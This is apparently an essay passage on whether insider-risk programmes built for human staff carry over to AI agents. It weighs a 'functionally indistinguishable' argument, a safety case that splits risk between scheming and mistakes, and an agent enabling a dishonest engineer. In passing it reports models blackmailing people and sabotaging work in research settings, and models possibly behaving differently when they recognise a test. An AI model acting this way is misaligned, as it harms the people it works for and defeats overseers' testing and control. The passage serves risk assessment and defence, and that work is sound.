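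A model's record is also better than an employee's in some ways. Martin and Mercer note that language models are endlessly patient and that developers can run large numbers of tests on them very quickly. No employer can put a job applicant through a thousand staged temptations. So for an unchanged model doing familiar work, past conduct may be a better guide than it is for people, provided that the model doesn't behave differently when it recognises a test. The verdict is therefore to restrict the assumption rather than abandon it. Its signposts would be a new version, a new kind of task, or another laboratory discovering a failure that the company hasn't tested for.

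### Whether agents pose the same risk as employees

Pistillo and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, argue that the insider risk from AI models is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk people pose. They describe an insider as having authorised access and taking actions that can damage national security, intentionally or not. AI models now run on classified American military networks, and the US military's GenAI.mil platform has reached more than 1.3 million users. In research settings, models have blackmailed people and sabotaged work. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that models that do this in tests won't necessarily do it in use.

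Pistillo and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on assumptions about fear, familiar motives, speed or stable identity, so it holds even if those assumptions fail. It supports the conclusion that insider-risk programmes should cover AI agents. Many don't, because they define an insider as a person. Pistillo and colleagues are right to call this a gap, and they suggest that it could make the risk from AI higher than the risk from staff.

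But the argument doesn't show that measures which work on people will work on AI. "Functionally indistinguishable" is a fair description of the possible losses, since a leaked file does the same damage whoever leaked it, but it is a poor guide to preventing them. Pistillo and colleagues partly accept this, since they want to adapt the existing measures and recommend testing a model in adversarial scenarios. They also say that the US government has successfully addressed insider threats from its personnel, which is hard to reconcile with Hanssen's two decades of spying or with Martin and Mercer's account of the evidence.

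*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) calls the analogy with human insiders "precise". It claims that the most dangerous human insiders have sincerely adopted a slightly wrong version of their organisation's goals, and that a misaligned model is like them. Martin and Mercer instead say that insiders recruited and directed by a capable outsider, such as a hostile state, can do the most harm. The survey also concludes that no test before deployment can detect such a misaligned model. But this follows from its definition of the model, which requires correct behaviour in tests, and it doesn't show how many such models exist.

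People can also overstate the differences between AI agents and human insiders. WorkOS argues that a system built to detect a disgruntled employee would find nothing to flag in an overeager agent. That is a good objection to searching for grievances, but an agent that can't reach the payment software can't damage it directly, whatever its motives. The differences most weaken vetting, deterrence and aftercare, because these depend on understanding or changing what an insider wants. Access limits and much of monitoring still work if they are modified.

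Barrett and colleagues had to make a similar distinction in their safety case. They had adopted Google DeepMind's assumption that oversight that works on employees works equally well on AI. They withdrew it because nobody had quantified it and no measurement could count against it. They replaced it with a testable claim about the share of deliberately planted harmful changes the company would prevent or detect, but they have not yet gathered the evidence for that claim.

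### Threats that the AI analysis had missed

So far the audit has looked for assumptions about human insiders that fail for AI. In August 2026 Barrett and colleagues reported a comparison in the other direction, checking their safety case against the NPSA's guidance on human insiders. The case was meant to show that the fictional company's coding agent had less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months. It and the guidance agreed that sabotage was an important risk, but the comparison also revealed several omissions:

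- The case said little about the loss of commercial secrets.
- It didn't consider that the agent might be a bad influence on employees, or might make a malicious employee more capable.
- It didn't consider that the agent might give an outsider access to the company's systems or data.
- It said little about motivation, because it assumed from the start that the agent was misaligned.

The last omission was deliberate and probably cautious, but the others are more worrying. Barrett and colleagues assigned human misuse to a separate safety case, which they considered reasonable for a research exercise. In a real project, they write, the omission might mean the engineers had focused on the wrong risks.

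How Barrett and colleagues divided the risk helps explain the problem. They allotted half of the 1 in 10,000 to harm involving human malice and half to harm without it, then split the second half equally between scheming and mistakes. Their rule assigns every possible harm to exactly one branch, based on its main cause. But when a dishonest engineer and an AI agent steal something together, the harm has two causes, and they note that they haven't yet tested the rule on such mixed cases.

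Suppose a dishonest engineer working alone has a 1% chance of stealing money without being caught, but a 20% chance with the agent's help. Suppose also that the agent would never try to steal on its own. A team that studies dishonest staff from old records will estimate the risk at 1%, and a team that studies the agent acting alone will estimate it at zero. Both are right about the case they studied, but neither studied the engineer using the agent, so their estimates add up to a twentieth of the real risk.

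Specialists in human insiders are less likely to make this mistake because they already expect the most harmful insiders to have outside help. The company can still use their experience here, even though it has abandoned their list of motives. It should have one team assess the engineer and the agent together, and test what the agent does when a person with legitimate authority asks for something harmful.
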